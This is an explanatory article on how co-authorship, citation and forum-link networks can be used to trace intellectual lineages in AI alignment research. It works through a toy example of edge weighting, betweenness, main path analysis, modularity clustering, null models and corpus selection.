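# Mapping alignment research lineages with co-authorship and citation networks

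## What is a research lineage, and what traces does it leave?

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems benefit people and avoid harmful outcomes. Its questions include how a machine could infer what people value, how to keep a system from learning goals its designers didn't intend, and how governments and companies might coordinate. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) found no generally accepted division of the field into subfields and noted that newcomers have trouble finding their way around it. Several groups have mapped the field using author lists, references, forum links and acknowledgments. Most of these maps record who worked together or who wrote about similar things, which doesn't establish that one line of research descended from another.

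An intellectual lineage is a chain of people in which each shaped the research questions, methods or assumptions of the next. *Reproduction of Scientists*, a study of doctoral training, uses the related idea of an academic family lineage, a chain of mentor-mentee relationships. This idea is easier to apply because a university can list its advisers, while nobody keeps a list of whose assumptions came from whom. But a record of supervision is only evidence that an adviser shaped a student's work, which the broader definition requires.

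### Collaboration, reading and shared topic

Teachers and students often write together, but so do equals, and the amount of joint work is a poor guide to how much one person shaped the other. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, studied over 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They used separate measures for how often each pair published together and how far the student's topics moved away from the mentor's. Students who relied heavily on direct collaboration with their mentors tended to have less citation impact later. *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (2026), on mentor-mentee pairs in the biosciences, also measures direct collaboration, continuity of topic and continuity of professional network separately. Both studies used pairs that were already known,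 and neither tried to infer from joint papers who had mentored whom.

Researchers can influence people who read their work without having any personal tie to them. In *Computational Prosopography across a Millennium*, Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026) built a network of 372,853 people from recorded teacher-student ties and traced it back from all 64 winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Of these lineages, 47 pass through Leibniz and only four through Newton. Both men developed the calculus, but Newton trained few successors, and later mathematicians who learned from his books do not appear as descendants. Chuma and colleagues stress that the counts also depend on who made it into the records.

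Shared topic is an unreliable sign of research lineage, since students can leave their mentor's field and unrelated researchers can work on the same problem. Xing and colleagues give the example of the anatomist Giuseppe Levi, who trained the Nobel laureates Salvador Luria, Renato Dulbecco and Rita Levi-Montalcini, all of whom moved into fields distinct from his. In the larger sample, the students with the highest long-term impact had diverged moderately from their mentors' topics, often after starting in an area that was secondary for the mentor. A map that groups people by topic would therefore separate some mentors from their students, including successful ones. (The sample covers only scientists with at least 20 articles, so it provides little evidence about students who left research early.) Such a map could also group people who arrived at the same problem independently. Kirchner and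 colleagues, who grouped alignment texts by similarity, cautioned that similar texts do not imply a similar method or research agenda.

### Five kinds of trace

Nobody can observe influence directly, so a map has to be based on what people put in writing. Alignment research leaves five main kinds of trace.

| Trace | What it records | Direction from teacher to student? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper | Two or more people signed the same work | None |
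| Citation | The authors of a newer work referred to an older one | Only an order in time, from newer work to older |
| Forum link | The writer of a post linked to another post or paper | Usually an order in time, as with citations |
| Acknowledgment | An author thanked someone for help | From helper to author, but the helper may be a peer or a student |
| Roster | A program or university listed who supervised whom | Yes |

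Joint papers are the most plentiful of these traces, and researchers have long used them as a stand-in for mentorship. Ke, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *A dataset of mentorship in science with semantic and demographic estimations*, call them an indirect signal, because mentoring can begin well before a student publishes and may never lead to a publication. They searched a large bibliographic database for the people in a crowdsourced record of mentorship, and papers written jointly by a mentor and mentee identified 353,377 of 774,733 researchers. Misspelled names and missing papers explain part of the shortfall, but some pairs had never published together.

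Even a detailed credit line does not show who taught whom. In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, for example, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) state that one of them analyzed the data and that all three designed the study and wrote the paper. They also thank seven people for comments and suggestions.

Citations and forum links are also less reliable than training ties when a map joins them into chains. If A trained B and B trained C, then C descends from A, and the chain can continue for many generations. But if C cites B and B cites A, C may never have opened A's work, or may have cited B only to disagree. Chuma and colleagues use this contrast to explain why teacher-student ties combine into long paths in a way that citations do not. These paths record who trained whom. Whether ideas travelled along them is, as Chuma and colleagues say, a separate question, and the graph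 provides little evidence about it.

### Doctoral family trees

Some disciplines have rosters that cover most of their history. The best known is the Mathematics Genealogy Project, which aims to list everyone who has received a doctorate in mathematics, with the person's name, university, year, dissertation title and adviser or advisers, according to its *Mission Statement*. Its founder, Harry Coonce, initially thought 10,000 entries would be a fine result, according to the project's *News* page. By March 23, 2025, the project had 322,780 entries.

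Physics Today's *Majority of mathematicians hail from 24 “families” of academic advisers* (2016) describes an analysis of the project's data, which then covered more than 200,000 mathematicians. The analysis traced 65% of them to 24 families. The largest family had 56,387 descendants and began with Sigismondo Polcastro, a 15th-century physician. Probably little of his medicine survives in the work of a modern number theorist, which is why a chain of teachers shouldn't be treated as a chain of ideas.

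Other fields have followed. Ke and colleagues extracted 743,176 mentorship relationships across 112 fields from the Academic Family Tree, a website where users enter mentorship ties. *Building the Brazilian Academic Genealogy Tree* (2017) draws on the Lattes Platform, a national database of researchers' CVs, and *Mining Academic Genealogies* does similar work for historians. In economics, RePEc Genealogy's *page for Yoshiaki Sugimoto* lists the university, the year and one adviser. The students section contains only a request for help completing the page. Such a blank could mean that there were no students or that no one has entered them.

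The links in these trees also represent different kinds of relationship, so a path of twenty links across nine centuries doesn't trace the same kind of influence throughout. Chuma and colleagues point out that the supervised research dissertation was invented in Germany in the 19th century. Earlier European doctorates were licenses to teach, which candidates earned through public disputation, and in the Islamic scholarly tradition a teacher licensed a student to transmit a particular text. The Mathematics Genealogy Project gives a similar warning about its early records.

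### The vocabulary of networks

A node is a single item in a network, and an edge is a link between two nodes. In a doctoral tree, each node is a person and each edge links an adviser to a student. Wollman's *CSAIL Academic Genealogy* contains such a graph for MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, with 1,322 nodes and 1,473 edges in June 2026. If everyone had a single adviser, there would be fewer edges than nodes, so the count suggests that some people had two or more, which makes "family tree" a loose name for these graphs. Adviser edges are directed, meaning that they have an arrow from adviser to student, while edges for joint papers have no arrow.

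A component is a set of nodes connected to one another by paths of edges, regardless of the edges' direction. When Malmgren and colleagues took 114,666 people from the Mathematics Genealogy Project, the largest component contained 90,211 of them. The rest were in small components or isolated. No mentor was recorded for 16,147 people, and 8,336 of those had no recorded students either. Most of them presumably had a mentor, so isolated nodes are often the result of missing records.

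Centrality is a family of measures of how important a node's position in a network is. The most relevant one for collaboration maps is betweenness centrality, which counts how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. Suppose Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, but Ana and Chloe have never written together. The shortest path between Ana and Chloe runs through Ben, so Ben scores one and the other two score zero. Ben would get the same score whether he was a senior figure who connects two groups or a student with two supervisors.

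Homophily is the tendency of links to join nodes of the same kind, measured as a share of links. Suppose 80 of 100 two-author papers pair people from the same laboratory. If there are two laboratories of equal size, random pairing would produce about 50 such papers, so 80 would indicate a strong preference for co-authors from the same laboratory. But if one of the two employs nine-tenths of the researchers, random pairing would produce about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so 80 would indicate no such preference.

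That baseline is a simple null model, a randomized version of a network that shows what a measure would be by chance. Malmgren and colleagues made a more careful one. They generated 1,000 random networks by repeatedly swapping students who had graduated in the same year between mentors, so that every mentor kept the same number of students with the same graduation dates but not the same people. The students of mentors who had trained fewer than three people went on to train 37% more students than expected from these networks. Chuma and colleagues found that 54 of the 64 lineages in their data converge on the same five medieval scholars, and in an earlier version they called this very unlikely to have arisen by chance. They withdrew the statement because they had no null model to support it.

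### Why alignment is an awkward case

Alignment researchers also share ideas outside journals and conferences. Kirchner and colleagues list the Alignment Forum (a curated online forum for the field), talks, semi-public manuscripts and notes, and instant messages. A forum post can include links and acknowledgments, much as a paper does, but instant messages usually leave no trace that a map could use.

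A doctoral tree would also miss much of the training that happens in mentoring programs, which pair newcomers with experienced researchers for weeks or months. Many people enter the field this way. The most prominent program is MATS, based mainly in Berkeley and London, which says it has trained over 527 researchers since late 2021. Its main program is full-time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and according to its *Autumn 2026* page, fellows should expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Some continue for a further 6 to 12 months. SPAR is part-time and remote, and offered more than 130 three-month projects in spring 2026. Only 10% of the 63 fellows in MATS's winter 2023-24 cohort had a PhD, although others were still studying for a degree.

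The ten-week tie between a MATS mentor and fellow resembles a doctorate in one respect. Applicants choose among streams led by mentors with their own research agendas, which MATS likens to applying to PhD supervisors. But the mentor's role varies widely. In some streams the mentors set the project's direction, while in others fellows have wide latitude to choose their own. Some fellows have several mentors at once. An edge labeled "mentored" would cover all of these arrangements, much as a single label in the mathematical data covers both a medieval examiner and a modern adviser.

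Programs also create many ties between peers. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 63% of surveyed alumni had met a research collaborator through the program. When two fellows from the same cohort write a paper together, they add an edge to the co-authorship network that does not represent descent.

The biographies that MATS publishes of selected alumni show the mentoring links a roster can add. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, mentored Nina Panickssery in summer 2023, and Panickssery has since mentored several cohorts at MATS and SPAR, which makes three generations within a few years. Johannes Treutlein worked with Hubinger in summer 2022 and only afterward began a PhD at CHAI, a research center at Berkeley, so a doctoral tree would leave out the earlier mentor. Jesse Hoogland was also in Hubinger's stream, on deceptive AI, but became interested during that time in how AI systems develop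 in training. Hoogland then helped organize the conferences from which a separate agenda, developmental interpretability, emerged. The roster justifies an arrow from Hubinger to Hoogland, but the arrow doesn't show how much of the new agenda came from Hubinger, from other fellows or from reading.

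## How is a network built from author lists and references?

To build a map, researchers collect records, merge variant names, draw edges, weight them, look for clusters and compare the result with what chance would produce. Their choices can change the map considerably, and a reader can follow them by hand in a small example.

Suppose a corpus (the set of works used to build a map) contains four papers, numbered in order of publication. M and A wrote the first, M and B the second, M, A and C the third, and A and D the fourth. M mentored A, B and C. D is A's peer and had no mentoring tie to M. The author lists don't show who mentored whom, so the example tests whether a network can recover this.

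### Collecting records and merging names

Most studies begin with a bibliographic database. Zhou and Karaman (2025), in *Networks of the Future*, searched Scopus for work on teams of humans and AI systems and found 986 records. Removing duplicates and incomplete records left 966 publications by 2,860 authors. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, filtered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, first by keyword and then with a language model, which left 6,442. They excluded preprints, partly because many authors post a paper online while waiting for a conference's decision, so the same work could count twice. In alignment research, the same work may also appear as a forum post. If the example's third paper entered the corpus twice, the ties among M, A and C would look stronger than they are.

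Names cause errors because one person may sign in several ways and two people may share a name. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman therefore built every network twice. One version identified authors by surname and first initial, which tends to merge different people, and the other used all initials, which tends to split one person into several. For the biomedical database MEDLINE, the two versions gave 1,090,584 and 1,520,251 authors for the same five years of papers. Even in the stricter version, a "T. Suzuki" had 1,697 papers, or about one a day, and Newman concluded that this was probably several people. Zhou and Karaman matched names automatically and checked the unresolved cases by hand, which is feasible for a few thousand authors. Some people write under pseudonyms on forums, so a map-maker also has to match usernames to the names on papers.

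### Drawing and weighting the edges

A co-authorship network has an edge between every pair of people who have co-authored a paper, so single-author papers add no edges. The example has five edges: M–A, M–B, M–C, A–C and A–D. The first three join M to a student, A–C joins two of M's students, and A–D joins two peers.

The simplest way to weight the edge between two authors is to count their joint papers, which bibliometricians call full counting. But a paper with *n* authors creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 edges, so a few papers with very long author lists can dominate the network. In a 2001 paper, Newman instead gave each pair of authors on a paper a weight of 1/(*n* − 1) and added up these weights over all their joint papers. This treats each author as dividing their time equally among the other *n* − 1 authors. A map of 200 AI safety papers uses 1/√(*n* − 1) instead.

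| Pair | Joint papers | Sum of 1/(*n* − 1) | Sum of 1/√(*n* − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M–A | 2 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.71 = 1.71 |
| M–B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M–C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| A–C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| A–D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With Newman's weight, each author's link weights add up to the number of papers they have written with others. M has three such papers, and M's link weights sum to 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 3. Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck (2016), in *Constructing bibliometric networks*, explain why the denominator has to be *n* − 1. If it were *n*, a three-author paper would add 2/3 to each author's total and a two-author paper only 1/2, so the papers would not count equally.

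The square-root variant does not preserve this equality. On a 50-author paper, each author has 49 links. Under Newman's weight each link is worth 1/49 and an author's links sum to 1, while under the variant each is worth 1/7 and they sum to 7. Large lab papers therefore count for more under the variant. Neither formula comes from data on how closely co-authors work, though the variant could be defended on the grounds that colleagues at a lab know each other better than a weight of 1/49 would imply. Newman called the equal division of time a rough approximation.

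The choice of weight can reverse a study's conclusion. Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues mapped co-authorship among 750 universities using 1.28 million publications from 2014. Under full counting, the universities formed one large group with little division by country. Under fractional counting, which is Newman's weight applied to universities, they separated largely by country. Only 702 publications (0.05%) had co-authors from more than 20 universities, but they accounted for 62% of the links under full counting. When the researchers removed these publications, the full-counting map also separated by country.

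None of the weights in the table distinguish mentoring from other collaboration. M–B is a mentoring tie and A–D is not, yet they have equal weights in every column. The same is true of M–C and A–C.

### Who is in the middle?

Betweenness centrality counts the shortest paths that run through a node. Where several paths are equally short, each counts for a fraction. M lies between A and B, between B and C, and between B and D, so M scores 3. A lies between M and D, between C and D, and between B and D, so A also scores 3. B, C and D score 0. Newman's count also includes the endpoints of each path, which would add the same amount to all five people here.

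M and A tie on betweenness, and they would tie on any other measure that uses only who signed with whom, whichever of the three weights it uses. This is because swapping M with A and B with D leaves the four author lists the same apart from their order. Identifying M as the mentor requires other information, such as a roster or the year each person began to publish. Algorithms that infer supervisors use clues of this kind.

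A data error can also produce the right answer by accident. Suppose A signed the fourth paper with a different initial and nobody merged the two names. The edge from A to D would disappear, A's betweenness would fall to 0 and M's to 2, and M would look like the only connector.

Newman also measured how much a person's connection to the network depends on a few collaborators. In a large archive of physics preprints, 64% of an average author's shortest paths to other scientists ran through a single co-author. That co-author isn't always the author's mentor. In the example, all of B's paths run through B's mentor, M, but all of D's run through A, who isn't D's mentor.

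Shortest paths can also take weights into account. A strong tie has to count as a short distance, so Newman set each tie's length to the inverse of its weight. This changed who looked central. D. Youm, a high-energy theorist with only three collaborators in the database, ranked fifth of about eight thousand by average distance to everyone else, because those three were well connected and Youm's ties to them were strong.

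### Four ways to use references

Unlike author lists, references show the order in which papers were written. Suppose that in the example the second paper cites the first, the third cites the first and second, and the fourth cites the second and third.

**Direct citation** links a paper to one it cites, such as the second paper to the first, and preserves their order in time. In the example, four of the five references go to a paper that shares an author with the citing one. The exception is the fourth paper's reference to the second. Someone measuring influence on other people might remove such self-citations, but that would also remove both references from C's paper to M's earlier work, where a mentor's influence on C might be visible.

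**Bibliographic coupling** links two papers that cite the same earlier work. Kessler (1963), in *Bibliographic coupling between scientific papers*, grouped papers by this criterion and found that the papers in a group had a strong logical relation to each other. Ma, Lee and colleagues note in *Bibliographic coupling* that the strength of the link between two papers stays fixed after publication because their reference lists don't change.

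**Co-citation** links two papers that a later work cites together. The third paper cites both the first and the second, so their co-citation count is one. If a fifth paper also cited both, the count would be two. Small (1973), in *Co‐citation in the scientific literature*, defined the measure and tried it on particle physics papers. The co-citation patterns differed significantly from those of coupling but broadly agreed with those of direct citation.

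Coupling and co-citation are useful for finding papers on related topics, but both relations are symmetric, so neither shows the order of papers in a lineage. Both also require choosing weights. Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues note that under full counting, a reference to a famous review article influences a coupling map far more than a reference to a little-cited paper on exactly the same problem, even though the latter is a better indication of the topic. They recommend giving every reference the same total weight.

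**Main path analysis**, which Hummon and Doreian introduced in 1989, finds the chain of citations whose links have the highest total path count. It reverses the arrows so that they run from older work to newer, then counts the complete paths that pass through each arrow. Batagelj's *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis* gives a fast way to calculate each count by multiplying the number of paths that lead to the start of an arrow by the number that lead onward from its end. In the example, three paths run from the first paper to the fourth: 1→2→4, 1→3→4 and 1→2→3→4. The arrows 1→2 and 3→4 each lie on two of these paths, and the other three arrows each lie on one. The main path is 1→2→3→4 because it has the highest total, 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, compared with 3 for each of the others.

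This path is chronological, but it isn't a chain of mentors and students. Reading it as a lineage would make B, who co-wrote the second paper, an ancestor of C, who joined for the third, even though M mentored both.

The method also requires that no chain of citations leads back to the paper it started from. Real data can break this rule when two papers cite each other's preprints or when a database treats all versions of a paper as one item. Batagelj's remedies include merging the papers in such a loop, deleting some of the links, and adding a separate "preprint" node for each paper in the loop. Forum posts edited after publication could cause the same problem.

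There is some evidence that citations follow a field's history. Batagelj recounts a 1964 study by Garfield and colleagues, which found that the citation links between events in the history of DNA largely coincided with Isaac Asimov's account. The case for singling out one main path is weaker. Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, tested the method on artificial networks and more than twenty real ones, and found no advantage over taking the path with the most links, as the example also suggests. They also found that a single path leaves out many papers of similar importance, so they recommend looking at all papers that lie on any longest path. They add that published successes are hard to interpret because researchers seldom publish negative results. Using more than one path can still leave out most papers. Ma and colleagues used a version that starts from several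 of the busiest links, and it kept 26 of 223 papers on bibliographic coupling.

### Finding clusters

A cluster is a group of nodes linked more densely to each other than to the rest. Most programs that look for clusters try to maximize modularity, a score that Newman and Girvan introduced in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* (2004). The version given by Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, is

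Q = Σ [ *l*/*L* − (*d*/2*L*)² ]

The sum runs over the clusters. *L* is the number of edges in the whole network, *l* is the number inside the cluster, and *d* is the sum of the degrees of the cluster's members, where a node's degree is its number of edges. The first term is the share of edges that fall inside the cluster. The second is the share expected if edges were placed at random while every node kept its degree. Q is zero when the whole network is one cluster and can approach 1 in strongly divided networks.

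In the example, *L* is 5 and the degrees are 3 for M, 3 for A, 2 for C and 1 each for B and D. Dividing the five people into {M, B} and {A, C, D} gives (1/5 − 0.16) + (2/5 − 0.36) = 0.08. The division {M, B, C} and {A, D} also scores 0.08, and no division scores higher. So the best clusters separate M from A, the student with whom M wrote most. Keeping M with all three students and leaving D alone scores −0.02, which is worse than not dividing the network. With Newman's weights, the same two divisions tie for the top score of about 0.05.

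Five people can be divided into clusters in 52 ways, but the number grows too fast for anyone to check every division of a real field. A widely used shortcut is the Louvain method, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues introduced in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (2008). Every node starts in its own cluster. The program goes through the nodes one by one, moving each to the neighboring cluster that raises Q most, or leaving it in place if no move raises Q. If the program starts with M in the example, M joins B, and then A joins D. Adding C to either pair would raise Q equally, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides. When no single move improves Q, the program turns each cluster into one node and repeats the process on the smaller network. Blondel and colleagues note that the result depends on the order in which the program visits the nodes. A person near a boundary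 may change clusters between runs, in which case the color of their dot on a map means little.

Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found a more serious defect. Louvain may move a node that was holding its cluster together, which can leave the remaining members in one cluster with no path between them within it. A mentor could be such a node if they have two groups of students who have never written with each other. In their experiments, up to 25% of Louvain's clusters were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Their Leiden method adds a step before turning clusters into single nodes. It breaks each cluster into individual nodes and merges them again only where they are well connected, so the cluster can split. Leiden guarantees connected clusters and runs faster than Louvain.

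Neither program can avoid a limit of modularity itself. Fortunato and Barthélemy showed that, in a network of *L* edges, maximizing modularity can merge two distinct groups when each has fewer than about √(*L*/2) internal edges, even if only one edge joins them. Their example is a ring of 30 groups of five people, with every possible edge inside each group and one edge between neighboring groups. The natural division into 30 groups scores 0.876, but merging them in pairs scores 0.888. In a co-authorship network with 20,000 edges, the threshold is about 100. Fourteen researchers who had all written with one another would have 91 edges among them, so they could be merged with a neighboring group. Larger groups can also be merged if they have more outside ties.

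Many programs have a resolution parameter, which multiplies the expected share of edges and so favors smaller or larger clusters. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011) found in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* that adjusting it doesn't solve the problem when cluster sizes vary widely. Low settings merge small groups, high settings split large ones, and in some of their test networks no setting recovered the true groups. Traag and colleagues describe another score, the constant Potts model, which avoids the resolution limit by requiring a minimum density of edges within clusters, although the user still has to choose the minimum. Blondel and colleagues suggest also examining the clusters from Louvain's earlier rounds. On the ring, the first round finds all 30 groups and the next merges them.

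### Comparing the result with chance

*Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* warns that clustering programs always produce some division, even of a random network. Modularity is typically between 0.3 and 0.7 for real networks with clear clusters, but it can also be high for random ones, so a modularity value, like homophily, needs to be compared with a null model.

Label shuffling keeps every edge in place and reassigns the labels at random. Suppose M and B work at one laboratory and A, C and D at another. Three of the five edges (M–B, A–C and A–D) join people from the same laboratory, so homophily is 60%. Across the ten ways to assign two people to the first laboratory and three to the second, homophily averages 40% and reaches 60% in three. A result this high would occur by chance three times in ten, so it is no evidence of a preference for colleagues.

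Degree-preserving rewiring keeps the labels and changes the edges. The program picks two edges and swaps their ends, so that M–B and A–D become M–D and A–B, and everyone keeps the same number of co-authors. After many swaps, the network shows the pattern that would arise if people kept their actual number of collaborators but chose them without regard to type. The example is too small for this test because the swap just described leads to the only other possible network, which has 20% homophily.

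Roytburg and Miller used both null models, with 1,000 random versions of each, to test whether safety and ethics researchers collaborate mainly within their own field. Both tests have a weakness here because Roytburg and Miller labeled authors by the keywords in their papers, so two people who write a paper together receive the same evidence from it toward their labels. This builds some homophily into the real network. Shuffling the labels removes it from the random versions, which makes the real network look more divided by comparison than it otherwise would.

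Rewiring also treats edges as independent, although a paper with three or more authors adds several at once. The third paper in the example created a triangle of three edges, which a swap can break up. Newman reported that papers with three or more authors account for about half of the tendency in these networks for two people who share a co-author to be co-authors themselves. A stricter null model would shuffle authors among papers while keeping the length of each author list and the number of papers per person.

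## Which works count as alignment research, and how does the choice change the map?

The choice of corpus can determine who ends up at the center of the map. In the four-paper example, M and A tied on betweenness with 3 each. If the second paper, by M and B, were a forum post and the map-maker left out forum posts, B would disappear, M's score would fall to 0 and A's would fall to 2. Leaving out the fourth paper instead would make M the only connector, as the unmerged name did.

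The choice of corpus can also reverse a trend. In their December 2020 *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel counted research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Technical papers from organizations with a safety focus fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. When papers from everyone else were included, the total fell only from 92 to 82, and including blog posts would have turned the fall into a rise. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop and warned against drawing strong conclusions from the data.

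### Four ways to draw the boundary

One approach is to pick a canon by hand, as in *What holds AI safety together?*, which covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by 1,815 authors. The social science PhD students who wrote it started from landmark papers, followed leads from forums, X and Google Scholar, and checked their selection against four reading lists. They considered selecting papers by keyword but worried that this would distort the picture of a fragmented field. A commenter replied that fellowship programs and nonprofits keep lists of their papers, about 185 for MATS alone, and that adding these would bring the corpus to perhaps 400 or 500. Many of the missing papers probably have fellows among their authors, so a hand-picked canon can leave out the newest researchers in a lineage.

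A list can also grow through citations. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that began with about 350 papers. Its author collected some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them, and the language model Claude classified about 3,000 of these as AI safety research. This method is circular for studying citations. Because nearly every added paper was required to cite the starting papers, those papers would look foundational no matter which ones the author had chosen.

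Keywords are easy to apply to a large collection, but they let in a lot of unrelated work. Roytburg and Miller tested theirs on 225 papers they had labeled by hand. The safety keywords caught 91% of the safety papers but also let in 41% of the papers they should have rejected. For ethics, the figures were 80% and 56%. The lists contained terms as broad as "testing" and "transparency". A language model then removed nearly half of the 11,831 papers that had matched a keyword. It rejected 65% of the matches from language-processing conferences but only 2% of those from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, so the keywords were much less precise for language-processing research. The model could not recover papers that the keywords had missed. The 91% may also be too high, because Roytburg and Miller took the test papers from the same surveys as the keywords.

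A trained classifier or a language model can instead classify papers by their whole title and abstract. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to apply a definition that its analysts had written and tested on sample articles. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, safety research aims to ensure that AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. The definition includes work on robustness, explainability and bias, but ordinarily excludes research agendas. This exclusion is awkward for a study of lineages because later researchers often take up agendas. It could remove papers such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Roytburg and Miller credit with defining a technical research agenda for the field.

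The broad definition produces a very large field. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with US authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published the most. The ten leading companies include the engineering firm Robert Bosch but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In the 200-paper canon, by contrast, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the most papers.

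*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a narrower boundary. A language model classified 55,794 papers accepted at three machine-learning conferences by their titles and abstracts, and labelled 2,328 as AI safety. Fairness and explainability went into other classes, although ETO would count much of that work. The study describes these boundaries as fuzzy and includes the model's reasoning for each paper so that readers can check it.

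The remaining approach is to start from organizations and collect what they produce. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws on 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, of which 1,178 counted as safety and reliability research. Such a corpus includes an independent researcher's work only if it was written with someone at one of the eleven institutions. Organizations' own lists can also be out of date, as Riedel and Deibel found when safety organizations had updated theirs only sporadically and most had to fill gaps when asked.

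### Selecting papers by motive

Riedel and Deibel collected papers from 17 organizations, including DeepMind, OpenAI and several university centers, and added others from reviews and bibliographies. They aimed for near-complete coverage of the organizations' formal works since 2016, about 360 items. Their coverage was less complete for about 570 other items, including older papers and blog posts.

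Riedel and Deibel's main inclusion rule is that a work must be motivated by the challenge of ensuring good outcomes from TAI and say something substantive about that challenge. It doesn't have to mention TAI, but they exclude it if its authors would probably have written it without that motivation. They acknowledged that judging motive is subjective, but thought the alternatives were worse. Requiring an explicit mention of TAI would penalize authors who avoid the subject for appearances' sake, while accepting everything relevant would let in every paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model).

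Dan Hendrycks's papers were a borderline case. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, one of the compilers guessed that the papers would exist even if nobody were motivated by TAI safety. The compiler added several of them but expected to drop them at the next review. Yet Kirchner and colleagues later found that Hendrycks had the second-highest number of articles in one of their five clusters. Removing his papers would also remove any co-authors with no other paper in the corpus.

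Selecting works by motive has some merit for tracing lineages, because shared assumptions are part of what a lineage passes on. It works less well for tracing methods. If an alignment researcher learned a technique from someone who had never thought about TAI, the rule would leave out the teacher's work, and the lineage would appear to begin with the student.

### Papers and forum posts in one corpus

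Kirchner and colleagues built on Riedel and Deibel's list, adding papers from two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own searches. This gave them 707 papers from arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research. In March 2022 they also collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum. Their full dataset included blogs, wikis, interview transcripts and more than 28,000 posts from LessWrong, a related forum. But they analyzed only the arXiv papers and Alignment Forum posts, which had a consistent format.

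Most researchers in this corpus had published fewer than five articles, while six had published more than 60. Forum posts usually had one author or a small team, partly because the forum did not let all users add co-authors until 2019. A co-authorship network would therefore miss some early collaboration.

To group the articles by content, Kirchner and colleagues used SPECTER, a language model for scientific documents that turns a title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar content get similar numbers. Many posts had no abstract, so they used the first two to five paragraphs instead. They then ran k-means, which places a chosen number of centers among the texts, assigns each text to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They chose five groups and conceded that the number was partly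 subjective.

| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Authors with the most articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | Levine (55), Abbeel (34), Dragan (29) |
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | Armstrong (154), Garrabrant (95), Demski (94) |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | Steinhardt (20), Hendrycks (17), Hubinger (14) |
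| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | Kokotajlo (21), Dafoe (19), Worley (11) |
| Value alignment | Learning and respecting human preferences | 670 | Armstrong (54), Byrnes (32), Christiano (29) |

(The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the two sources contain, so the counts may be unreliable.)

The clusters mostly have different leading authors, even though SPECTER received no author names, which suggests that the clusters correspond to real differences in what people work on. Stuart Armstrong is an exception, leading two clusters and ranking among the top five authors in two others. The cluster labels are weaker evidence, because Kirchner and colleagues chose them partly by looking at who dominated each cluster.

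A cluster can have a dominant author without being that author's school. Armstrong's 154 articles on foundations would top that cluster even if nobody else in it had read them. The clusters also partly reflect where and when people published. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv, and position on the map was related to publication date. To show that a cluster contained a lineage, a researcher would need evidence of contact, such as a roster or an acknowledgment, and evidence that the contact changed what the later author worked on.

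An apparent drop in arXiv papers after 2019 turned out to be an artifact of how Kirchner and colleagues had collected them. Forum posts kept increasing over the same period, and the team suspected that they had missed recent papers because their starting list dated from 2020. They trained a classifier to distinguish the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that these cited. Its AUC was 0.75, meaning that, given one random paper of each kind, it would score the alignment paper higher about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing.

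They then applied the classifier to arXiv's AI section and added the 4,621 papers that scored above a threshold. The apparent fall disappeared, and arXiv papers increased about as fast as forum posts. The original five clusters still occupied distinct regions of the map. Missing papers probably explain the fall, but the new curve is weak evidence of how fast alignment research grew. The classifier added more than six times as many papers as the original list contained, and some were probably false positives. If arXiv's AI section was growing, even a constant rate of false positives would have produced a rising curve.

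### The peer-reviewed literature

The field looks very different when the corpus is mainly peer-reviewed work. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched the academic databases Web of Science and Scopus in November 2023. A paper had to contain a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". Their search found 2,666 papers, and they added 117 more by following references from 11 influential works. After reading abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383. They excluded papers that were too specific to one application or whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI.

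They then mapped terms that appeared together in titles and abstracts. The map has four clusters: human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning (using rewards to train systems while avoiding dangerous behavior), supervised learning (mainly classification), and adversarial attacks and defenses. In a separate count by type of risk, the largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with undesirable behavior, including corrigibility (designing AI systems that accept correction).

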